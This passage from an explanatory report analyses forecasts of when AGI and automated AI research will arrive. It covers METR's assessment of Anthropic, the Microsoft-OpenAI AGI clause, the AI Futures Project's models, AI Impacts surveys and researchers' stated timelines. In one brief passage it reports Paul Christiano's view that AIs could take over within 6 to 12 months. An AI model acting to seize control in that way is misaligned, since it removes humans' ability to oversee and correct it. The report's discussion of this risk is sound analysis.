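If AI already does this much for researchers, better AI should do more, and progress would speed up again. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. It is naive because it starts with an uncertain speed-up on tasks with clear answers and assumes that the speed-up compounds without hitting an obstacle. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

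The assessment still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz hadn't expected the surprise, because people inside the companies had been saying for some time that their private information pointed to short timelines. If that's right, the documents contained little that hadn't already come out in interviews. METR added a number from outside Anthropic and a reason to take the interviews more seriously.

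### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for several years its contract gave it rights only to technology that came before AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, so the board could have cut off its largest investor from later models by declaring AGI.

The companies changed the test for AGI more than once. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for OpenAI's early investors. That test has almost nothing to do with the definition in OpenAI's charter, but disputes about it can at least draw on financial figures.

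In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

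These terms show that both companies' lawyers took AGI before 2030 seriously enough to write rules for it. Contracts often cover events that the parties consider unlikely, so the terms aren't evidence of how likely either side thought it was.

In April 2026 the companies revised the agreement again, and the revenue payments now run through 2030 regardless of what OpenAI's technology can do. Siegler connects this agreement to Greg Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

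The dates of these changes affect how some of the statements in the previous section read. When Sam Altman told Forbes early in 2026 that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, a verified declaration would still have ended Microsoft's share of the revenue. Altman took the claim back within days, and Satya Nadella, whose company stood to lose the money, said AI wasn't anywhere close. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, the claim no longer had financial consequences under the contract. This doesn't prove that the contract shaped what anyone said, but its terms make Nadella look less like a disinterested skeptic.

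### OpenAI's research targets

On the day it announced the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI also published its targets of building an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated researcher by March 2028. Altman warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. Companies often set targets they expect to miss, so these dates are weaker evidence of what OpenAI expects than a forecast would be.

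OpenAI's deadline for the intern fell in the month it released GPT-6 Astra. A lab might well ask an intern to watch over a training run, and earlier models had helped do that for Astra. But OpenAI had not said what an intern must be able to do, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it met the target. Anthropic's threshold has a published definition, and METR could argue with the company about the 1.97 figure, but OpenAI's target has no such figure to dispute.

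### Spending as a forecast

Companies also reveal something about their expectations when they sign contracts for data centers and chips. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the inputs with real predictive value for AI forecasting, because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to future spending on computing power at roughly $800 billion, while The Register, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*, puts them at nearly $1 trillion. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace. If Anthropic paid the $800 billion evenly over ten years (a hypothetical schedule), it would owe $80 billion a year, not much more than it already takes in. Over five years it would owe $160 billion a year, and revenue would have to more than double to cover the computing bill.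 That would be a lot to ask of most companies, but Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. The commitments imply that Anthropic expects customers to buy much more AI, which they could do without AI reaching the level of a Nobel laureate in any field.

Companies can make large bets without much confidence that they will succeed. A project that costs C and returns V if it succeeds, and nothing otherwise, is worth doing whenever the probability of success is above C/V. A $100 billion data center with a possible return of $1 trillion is therefore worth building if its chance of success is above 10%. An executive who thinks AGI by 2030 is unlikely might still build for it, especially if a competitor is building too.

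The companies that spend the most also tend to make the boldest claims, but their spending doesn't independently confirm those claims. The same beliefs may drive both, and bold claims help companies raise the money they spend. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict, a standard that a company's capital budget doesn't meet.

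Spending would be stronger evidence about timelines if some of the money depended on when AGI arrived. The revenue share in the old Microsoft agreement depended on this until the two companies removed the condition.

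## What advocates publish

The AI Futures Project publishes nearly all the reasoning behind its AI timelines, which companies rarely do. This includes its equations, the guesses used as inputs and a log of changes to its forecasts. The project also campaigns for its own policy proposals, so its forecasts need the same scrutiny as a company's.

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the project after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, in what Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a dramatic split. His colleague Eli Lifland is a superforecaster who ranks first in RAND's forecasting initiative. The project is best known for *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In it, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy and were not recommending anything. By November 2026 the group was recommending an industry-wide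 pause.

### From time horizons to a date

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes how the group turns METR's time horizons into a date for the Automated Coder. Roughly, the steps are:

1. Extrapolate METR's trend, and guess what horizon an Automated Coder would need.
2. Convert that horizon into "effective compute", which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software.
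3. Project how quickly the leading company's effective compute will grow. The expected slowdown in chips and research staff pushes the date later.
4. Add the help that AI gives to researchers. Better coding AI means faster experiments, which lead to better software and then to better coding AI. This pulls the date earlier.
5. Run the calculation many times with different inputs to get a probability for each year. Each forecaster then adjusts the result by judgment.

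Only some of the inputs come from data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. In December 2025 Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030, but he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo had a hunch that the model's dates were too late, but he mostly deferred to the model.

A simplified version of the first step shows how much the date depends on the guesses. If an Automated Coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 9.3 times from the Mythos preview's 3.1 hours. At four months per doubling, that takes 37 months from May 2026, or until mid-2029. Requiring three working years instead of one adds six months, while a doubling time of 5.5 months instead of four adds fourteen.

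The forecast depends most on whether doublings get easier. If each one took 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings would take 25 months, and an infinite number would take 40. If each took 10% more time, the 9.3 doublings would take 57 months. A small change in the assumed trend therefore moves the date from mid-2028 to early 2031. (The real model applies this adjustment to effective compute, not calendar time.) The group favors a trend that speeds up because it expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of any length, which would require an infinite horizon.

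Thomas Kwa of METR found that this one input could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has 8 inputs instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It assumes that AI never fully automates AI research, and its median for 99% automation is late 2032. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and puts little weight on the exact year. He based it on the AI Futures Model and had to guess most of the inputs, so it isn't an independent forecast, but it does test whether the original's complexity drives the result.

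### Coding uplift and revenue

By August 2026 the group itself had doubts about the time-horizon method, because no finite horizon may be long enough to define an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. Their favorite uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If uplift is u today, the doubling time is d, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

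d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These give May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | 44 months | spring 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |
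| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The required uplift is mostly guesswork but barely affects the date. Today's uplift affects it much more and should be measurable, but the measurements differ. The figure of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study, which probably understates the benefit because engineers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff.

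The doubling time also relies on those staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The AI Futures Project discloses in a footnote that the first number is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the rise could come from comparing different kinds of average. Kokotajlo's five-month estimate is more cautious than the surveys imply, partly because he deferred to colleagues.

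The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. This made him somewhat more confident, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating what dates they would produce. But he guessed the inputs to all three methods himself. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for uplift.

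### Later, then earlier

The project has also reconstructed its forecasters' earlier views. Kokotajlo defines AGI as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2018 his median forecast for its arrival was around 2070, and by the end of 2022 it had fallen to 2027. It was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and December 2030 by January 2026. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median went from 2031 to January 2035.

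Kokotajlo's r for those nine months was about 3, higher than any executive's in the comparison. An r of 1 means that a date recedes by a year every year. Better modeling explains more of the change than new evidence does. The group came to expect less help from AI in the years before full coding automation, which moved its forecast for that milestone back by three to five years.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had continued the fast growth in time horizons, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, so he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need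 from three years to one.

The August update brought the dates forward once more and added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three use the same model, yet their 90th percentiles span 40 years. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The group adopted this condition in August, after realizing it had never made clear whether its forecasts assumed this, so its older dates aren't strictly comparable. The condition makes sense for a group that wants a slowdown, but it means the dates apply only if the group's campaign fails.

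### How newspapers overstated the retreat

In January 2026, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for dangerous AI. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". He had moved his dates later, but by much less than readers would have thought from the coverage.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in news coverage of the forecasts. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the most likely year in the old forecast, 2027, with the new model's output for median inputs. They also treated the date on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site used Lifland's inputs by default.

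Comparing a forecaster's mode with their median can suggest a delay that didn't happen. The hypothetical forecaster at the start had a mode of 2031 and a median of 2036, so a newspaper that compared the two would report a five-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved by about two and a half years.

In October, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still mistakenly reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2034, a delay of seven years. By then he had moved his dates earlier twice.

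The group accepts some of the blame because it hadn't prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely year. It has changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first, and *AI 2027* now has a note explaining that 2027 was the most likely year and that the authors' medians were later. But the title still contains a single year, and far more people will remember that year than read the note.

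### The November forecast

The August forecasts were out of date in less than three months. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the forecast chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

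All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The group also reran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. The matching runs were unusual, and the group believes something in the model was wrong but isn't sure what, which weakens this otherwise sound way of using new evidence. The simple extrapolations are less detailed, but they don't depend on a model under which the observed result was so unlikely.

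In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) mainly objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI late often accept that AI will get very good at AI research, but doubt that this will quickly produce AI that is good at everything else, because a company may have to collect data from other fields at the speed those fields operate. METR's report has no evidence on that step. Tadepalli's argument undermines the 35–65% forecast more than the forecast for AI research.

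Others who take short timelines seriously also disagree about what will happen and how soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

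The November update made the AI Futures Project's forecast less independent of the companies, because the update's largest single piece of evidence is METR's partly redacted report from inside Anthropic. If the project and Anthropic's executives now name similar years, they are partly relying on the same data.

### Campaigning with and without a date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, but they decline to say when it will arrive. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that outcomes can be easier to predict than timing. For example, anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without being able to trace each molecule. Because their position includes no date, the passage of time cannot refute it, but it also offers little help to a government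 deciding whether to pass a law this year or in ten years.

Other campaigners cite someone else's timeline. The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, refers to AI companies' stated goal of building it in the coming decade. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposes a 20-year halt, but that figure is not a forecast.

People who want faster development don't share a timeline either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He extrapolated growth in effective compute and argued that the United States had to build AGI before China did. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) argues that slowing AI down will cost lives, but gives no date for AGI. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that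 predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong, and used this to argue against people who wanted strict rules. A near date can support either a race or a pause, depending on what the speaker expects to happen when AGI arrives.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They mainly dispute how fast AI will spread through the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and adoption, and they expect adoption to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. For example, hospitals can't safely let a model take over diagnosis just because it passes a medical exam.

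One of their examples is an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is more than two years old and AI use has grown a lot since, but having tried a tool is still different from having reorganized work around it.

They also reject the idea of a single date. In a 2025 follow-up essay, they argued that AGI isn't a useful milestone because no single threshold of ability would cause a sudden change in the economy. If they're right, even a perfect forecast of AGI would do very little to help a labor ministry predict when to expect unemployment.

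They make fewer claims about ability itself, but they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions can be tested, unlike most arguments about AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is weakest inside the AI companies. Anthropic doesn't need a regulator's approval or a new generation of managers to let its models write its code. But progress could be fast inside the companies and still slow down wherever it depends on the outside world. That part of their argument still holds, and Tadepalli's objection is close to it.

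In a joint statement in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. They still disagree about whether such a system is coming soon and, to a lesser extent, about how much a definition can settle.

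### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that large language models learn statistical patterns without building reliable internal models of the world, and that this explains why they make things up and fail on unfamiliar problems. He thinks AGI is possible, but that making the same kind of system larger will not produce it. He also thinks AI can do harm, and he signed the 2023 open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful models.

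The strongest version of his argument accounts for how much AI has improved since he began making it. In 2025 he argued that recent gains came partly from connecting language models to code interpreters and other conventional software, the kind of hybrid he had recommended for years. Nvidia's gains on ARC-AGI-3 from changing only the harness fit this view reasonably well. But this version is about which methods will work. If companies are already building the hybrids he wanted, he could be right about the methods and AGI could still arrive soon.

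Marcus has also accepted tests that could prove him wrong. In late 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI could do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-caliber discovery. He co-wrote "A Definition of AGI" (2025), which compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition and scores GPT-5 at 57%. So he accepts that AGI can be defined and forecast, which Narayanan and Kapoor largely don't.

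Critics who call AI predictions hype are often objecting to the evidence behind them. In 2025, a group of scientists wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to object to an official forecast that they thought relied on companies' marketing. A reader can accept that objection and still expect AGI soon for other reasons.

### Open to inspection, but hard to replicate

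The AI Futures Project publishes far more of the work behind its forecasts than any executive does. Anyone can change an input on its website and see how the forecast date changes. Its forecasters give 10th and 90th percentiles, so a reader can tell that Lifland's forecast of January 2030 is very uncertain. They also grade their past predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

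Openness makes errors easier to find, but someone outside the group still has to look for them. The three people who chose the inputs to the August forecasts work together closely. Kwa's model is a useful check, but it is partly based on theirs. A better test would be for another team to start with different assumptions, use data the group hadn't already seen, and publish its forecast date before comparing it with theirs.

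FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected, according to a copy of its account on Longterm Wiki.

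## What surveys of AI researchers find

The AI Futures Project's dates come from three people who work closely together. A survey can cover thousands of people, few of whom campaign for anything, but the best survey of AI researchers is getting old. The latest published results from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, are from October 2023. The group surveyed researchers again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads the work, wrote in its *FAQ* in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". By May 2026, the group had not posted them on its blog.

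A survey's answers can be much older than its publication date. The journal version of the 2023 survey came out in October 2025, two years after people answered. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a 50% chance of its version of HLMI by 2040 to 2050, but its respondents answered in 2012 and 2013.

Newer surveys have mostly covered topics other than timelines. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers on what worries them most about AI. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which over half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. A more recent survey does include a date, but its experts all work for Anthropic. Sacher, Cotter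 and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

The 2023 survey therefore remains the main evidence on when researchers in general expect human-level AI. Its respondents had seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but not models that reason at length before answering or agents that work on software for hours. They may have changed their minds after three years of rapid progress.

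### Who answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading AI journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. After a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate, they offered everyone $50. They received answers from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses, and the views of the other 85% are unknown.

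This method reaches many researchers who never appear in the news, and it gives a junior co-author's answer the same weight as a famous professor's. But researchers can publish papers about AI without thinking about when it will match people. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought about that extensively, so most of the answers are probably quick guesses by people who know the technology well.

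### From answers to a curve

The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fitted to each respondent's three answers is a curve whose density at a wait of t years is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

where k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 17 puts those points at 5, 20 and 53 years. It misses the last answer slightly because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points.

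For n respondents, the averaged curve puts the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t at

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the headline date is the year when F reaches 50%. Averaging probabilities handles extreme answers better than averaging dates would. Some respondents wrote "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. Averaging the dates would let one such person push the result out by tens of thousands of years. In the averaged curve, that person just adds nothing to the probability for any year this century.

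The combined date may still not match anyone's view. If half of a group were certain that HLMI would arrive within 10 years and the other half were certain it would take at least 50, the averaged probability would stay at 50% from year 10 to year 50. Any year in that period could be given as the date by which the group sees a 50% chance of HLMI, although nobody in the group expects it to arrive then.

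Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and averaging require judgment calls. These choices affect the forecast dates more when the averaged curve is shallow. The HLMI curve takes 20 years to rise from 10% to 50%, and the curve for full automation of labor takes 79. At those average slopes, a choice that shifted both curves by five percentage points would move the HLMI date by about two and a half years and the full automation date by about ten.

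### How the dates moved

AI Impacts has asked nearly identical questions in three waves of the survey, so changes between them are easier to interpret than changes in an executive's remarks. The table gives the even-odds year from each wave.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then became 13 years earlier in the next 14 months. The r for those months is about −11, while the most negative r among the executives was −2.1. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also added four venues to the two covered in 2022, but respondents who had published at the original two gave very similar answers, so the larger sample probably doesn't explain the earlier date.

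Forecasts for specific tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 identical tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. On average, the expected date moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. For 15 of the 18 tasks that also appeared in the 2016 survey, researchers in 2023 gave a later date than researchers had in 2016. If respondents had based their HLMI forecasts on individual abilities, the two sets of forecasts would probably have moved together more closely. A general change of mood after ChatGPT would explain these results at least as well.

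The order in which respondents expected AI to acquire abilities also looks dated. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable mathematical theorems. Within nine months of the survey, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since progressed from contest problems to research mathematics.

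Nobody can calculate from the researchers' 2023 answers what date they would give today, and the two obvious adjustments to the 2047 figure move it in opposite directions. The averaged curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027. If it doesn't arrive by then and nothing else has changed, the new median is the year when the old curve reaches 55%, or around 2050. But a lot has changed, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts' recent forecasts were too slow, so the researchers might well give an earlier date today.

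### Every task and every job

The 69-year gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor is hard to justify from the wording of the questions. Full automation requires that "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", and if machines can already do every task, as HLMI requires, it is hard to see which job they could not do. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents shouldn't explain the gap, which has exceeded 60 years in all three surveys.

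Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they describe two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who worried about a war or a long economic collapse could have allowed for it only in their answer to the other question. This difference seems too small to explain a 69-year gap, unless researchers are far more pessimistic about civilization than their other answers suggest.

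The order of the questions seems a better explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, so they had a difficult case in mind when they reached the final question, perhaps a job that depends on trust or delicate handwork. The HLMI question didn't follow that exercise, and "every task" may have made respondents think of the kinds of tasks researchers test models on.

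If that's right, neither answer is obviously better. Thinking of hard cases is a good way to forecast an event that requires machines to handle all of them, which favors the later date. But people who focus on one job that seems hard to automate may forget that the question is whether machines could do it, not whether customers would accept it.

A third question in the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. If an area covers a fraction f of the distance in T years, it needs another

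T × (1 − f) / f

years at the same pace. Someone who has seen 40% of the distance covered in 10 years would therefore expect to wait 15 more. The median result was 19 years, much closer to the 24-year wait for HLMI than to the 93-year wait for full automation. However, it describes a typical area of AI, and HLMI has to wait for the slowest.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also found that answers depended on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. A perfectly consistent person would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

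People asked for a year put even odds at 2040, 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for a probability implied 2057, 34 years away. AI Impacts combined the two groups to get its published date of 2047. Asking everyone the same version of the question could have moved that date seven years earlier or ten years later.

One likely reason is that the second version lets people avoid committing to a date. Someone who gives chances of 5%, 20% and 40% for the three periods hasn't said when HLMI becomes more likely than not, so that year has to come from the fitted curve, beyond the last period the survey asked about. Someone who must name a 50% year may choose one within their own career. Respondents may also take the periods as a hint about what the survey's designers consider plausible.

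These effects are a good reason not to treat 2047 as precise. They cast less doubt on the change between surveys, because AI Impacts used both versions each time. Even the 2023 group that gave later dates expected a shorter wait than the 37 years in the combined 2022 result.

### Will scaling be enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. The report's panel had surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them in universities and a fifth in corporate research. The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

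The question doesn't mention a date, so the result doesn't show that researchers think AGI is far off, though people often quote it as evidence of that. A respondent could believe that current methods will fail but somebody will find better ones by 2030, or that scaling will work but take 40 years because chips and electricity are expensive.

The answer also depends on what counts as a current approach. Todd lists four sources of recent progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), letting models think for longer, and building software around them that lets them act as agents. Respondents who took "scaling" to mean making language models larger could say that later progress proved them right, since much of it came from the last three. Someone who considers all four current approaches would see the same progress as evidence against the majority. As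 with Gary Marcus's argument, the majority could be right about the method and that still wouldn't establish the date.

### Company researchers and academics

The AAAI figure doesn't show whether academics and company researchers disagree. The 24% of respondents who didn't think scaling was unlikely to work could include every company researcher in the sample or none of them. Even if every company researcher was skeptical, at least 70% of the other respondents must have been too.

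Other surveys compare industry and academia on subjects other than timelines, so they don't show whether the two groups' timelines differ. According to Tech Brew (2025), 25% of people working in the AI industry thought companies should be allowed to train on any publicly available data, while academics' views were closer to those of the British public, at 20%. AI Impacts reports that in its 2023 survey, both industry and academic researchers gave a median chance of at least 5% that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

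In all three AI Impacts surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2016, the first group expected it in about 30 years and the second in about 74.

The best recent evidence on company employees comes from Sacher and colleagues' survey of Anthropic staff. More than half of those surveyed thought that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of what they do now, compared with only 5% of US workers asked about their own jobs. Handling 80% of a job is a much lower bar than HLMI, since the remaining 20% could include the hardest parts. Not all of the staff are researchers, but they have unusually direct experience of AI at work. Among staff, 59% say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Some of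 the difference in forecasts may therefore come from what people have seen AI do in their own jobs.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. It refers to the leading companies' belief that they "could be close to automating AI research". Signatories could agree that the companies believe this without believing it themselves. Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025, went further in a comment beside the statement, writing that frontier labs were "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" on almost every measure of intelligence.

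A petition is a poor substitute for a survey because people who disagree don't sign it. But this one shows that chief executives and groups like the AI Futures Project are not the only ones concerned about fast automation of AI research. Its signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Thinking Machines, a rival company.

### What prominent researchers have said

Journalists often turn to a few famous researchers instead of a survey. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind current AI. Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy were among the founding team at OpenAI. Their recent estimates refer to quite different events:

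| Researcher | When | Event | Stated wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | August 2025 | AGI | 5–20 years |
| Hinton | November 2025 | A machine that always wins a debate with a person | Less than 20 years |
| Bengio | November 2025 | AI that can handle an employee's work in areas such as software, if a trend continues | About 5 years |
| LeCun | November 2025 | Significant progress toward a new kind of AI system | 5–10 years |
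| Karpathy | October 2025 | AI that does any economically valuable task at least as well as people | About 10 years |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people | 5–20 years |

The November remarks by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun come from one panel at a Financial Times event in London. The moderator asked when machines would reach human-level intelligence, and each answered a slightly different question. Bengio based his figure on extending a trend in the length of tasks AI can plan and carry out, and he warned against confident claims about timing. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, treated a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as all plausible through 2030.

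LeCun is much more skeptical than Bengio, though their answers sound similar. He thinks finding a better approach might take five to ten years, with human-level AI coming some time after that. He argues that language models can't reach it because they don't learn how the physical world works. He also objects to the term AGI because he considers human intelligence highly specialized. LeCun has since left Meta to start a company that builds the kind of system he recommends, so he now has a commercial interest in being right about the method.

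Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years in May 2023 and repeated it in August 2025. Both ends of the range therefore moved one year later for each year that passed, which is an r of 1. He has always attached a lot of uncertainty to the range, which may be more a way of saying "soon enough to worry about, and I don't know" than a calculation. Sutskever gives the same range, but he was Hinton's doctoral student, so the match probably shouldn't count as separate confirmation. He also runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, so his forecast is partly an executive's.

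Karpathy uses a demanding definition of AGI, close to the one he remembers OpenAI using in its early days. It includes physical work, which many people in the industry now leave out. He said his timelines were five to ten times longer than those he would hear at a San Francisco AI party, but still optimistic compared with those of outright skeptics. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically only started working in December. He didn't give a new date for AGI then, but unreliable agents had been one of his reasons for expecting it to take a decade.

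Most of these estimates fall between the executives' dates and the survey's. The middle of Hinton's and Sutskever's range is around 2038, and Karpathy's decade ends in 2035. The estimates may differ from the survey's 2047 partly because AI progressed for two years between the survey and the interviews, and partly because none of the five was asked about machines that do every task more cheaply than people. The estimates are about a year old and predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

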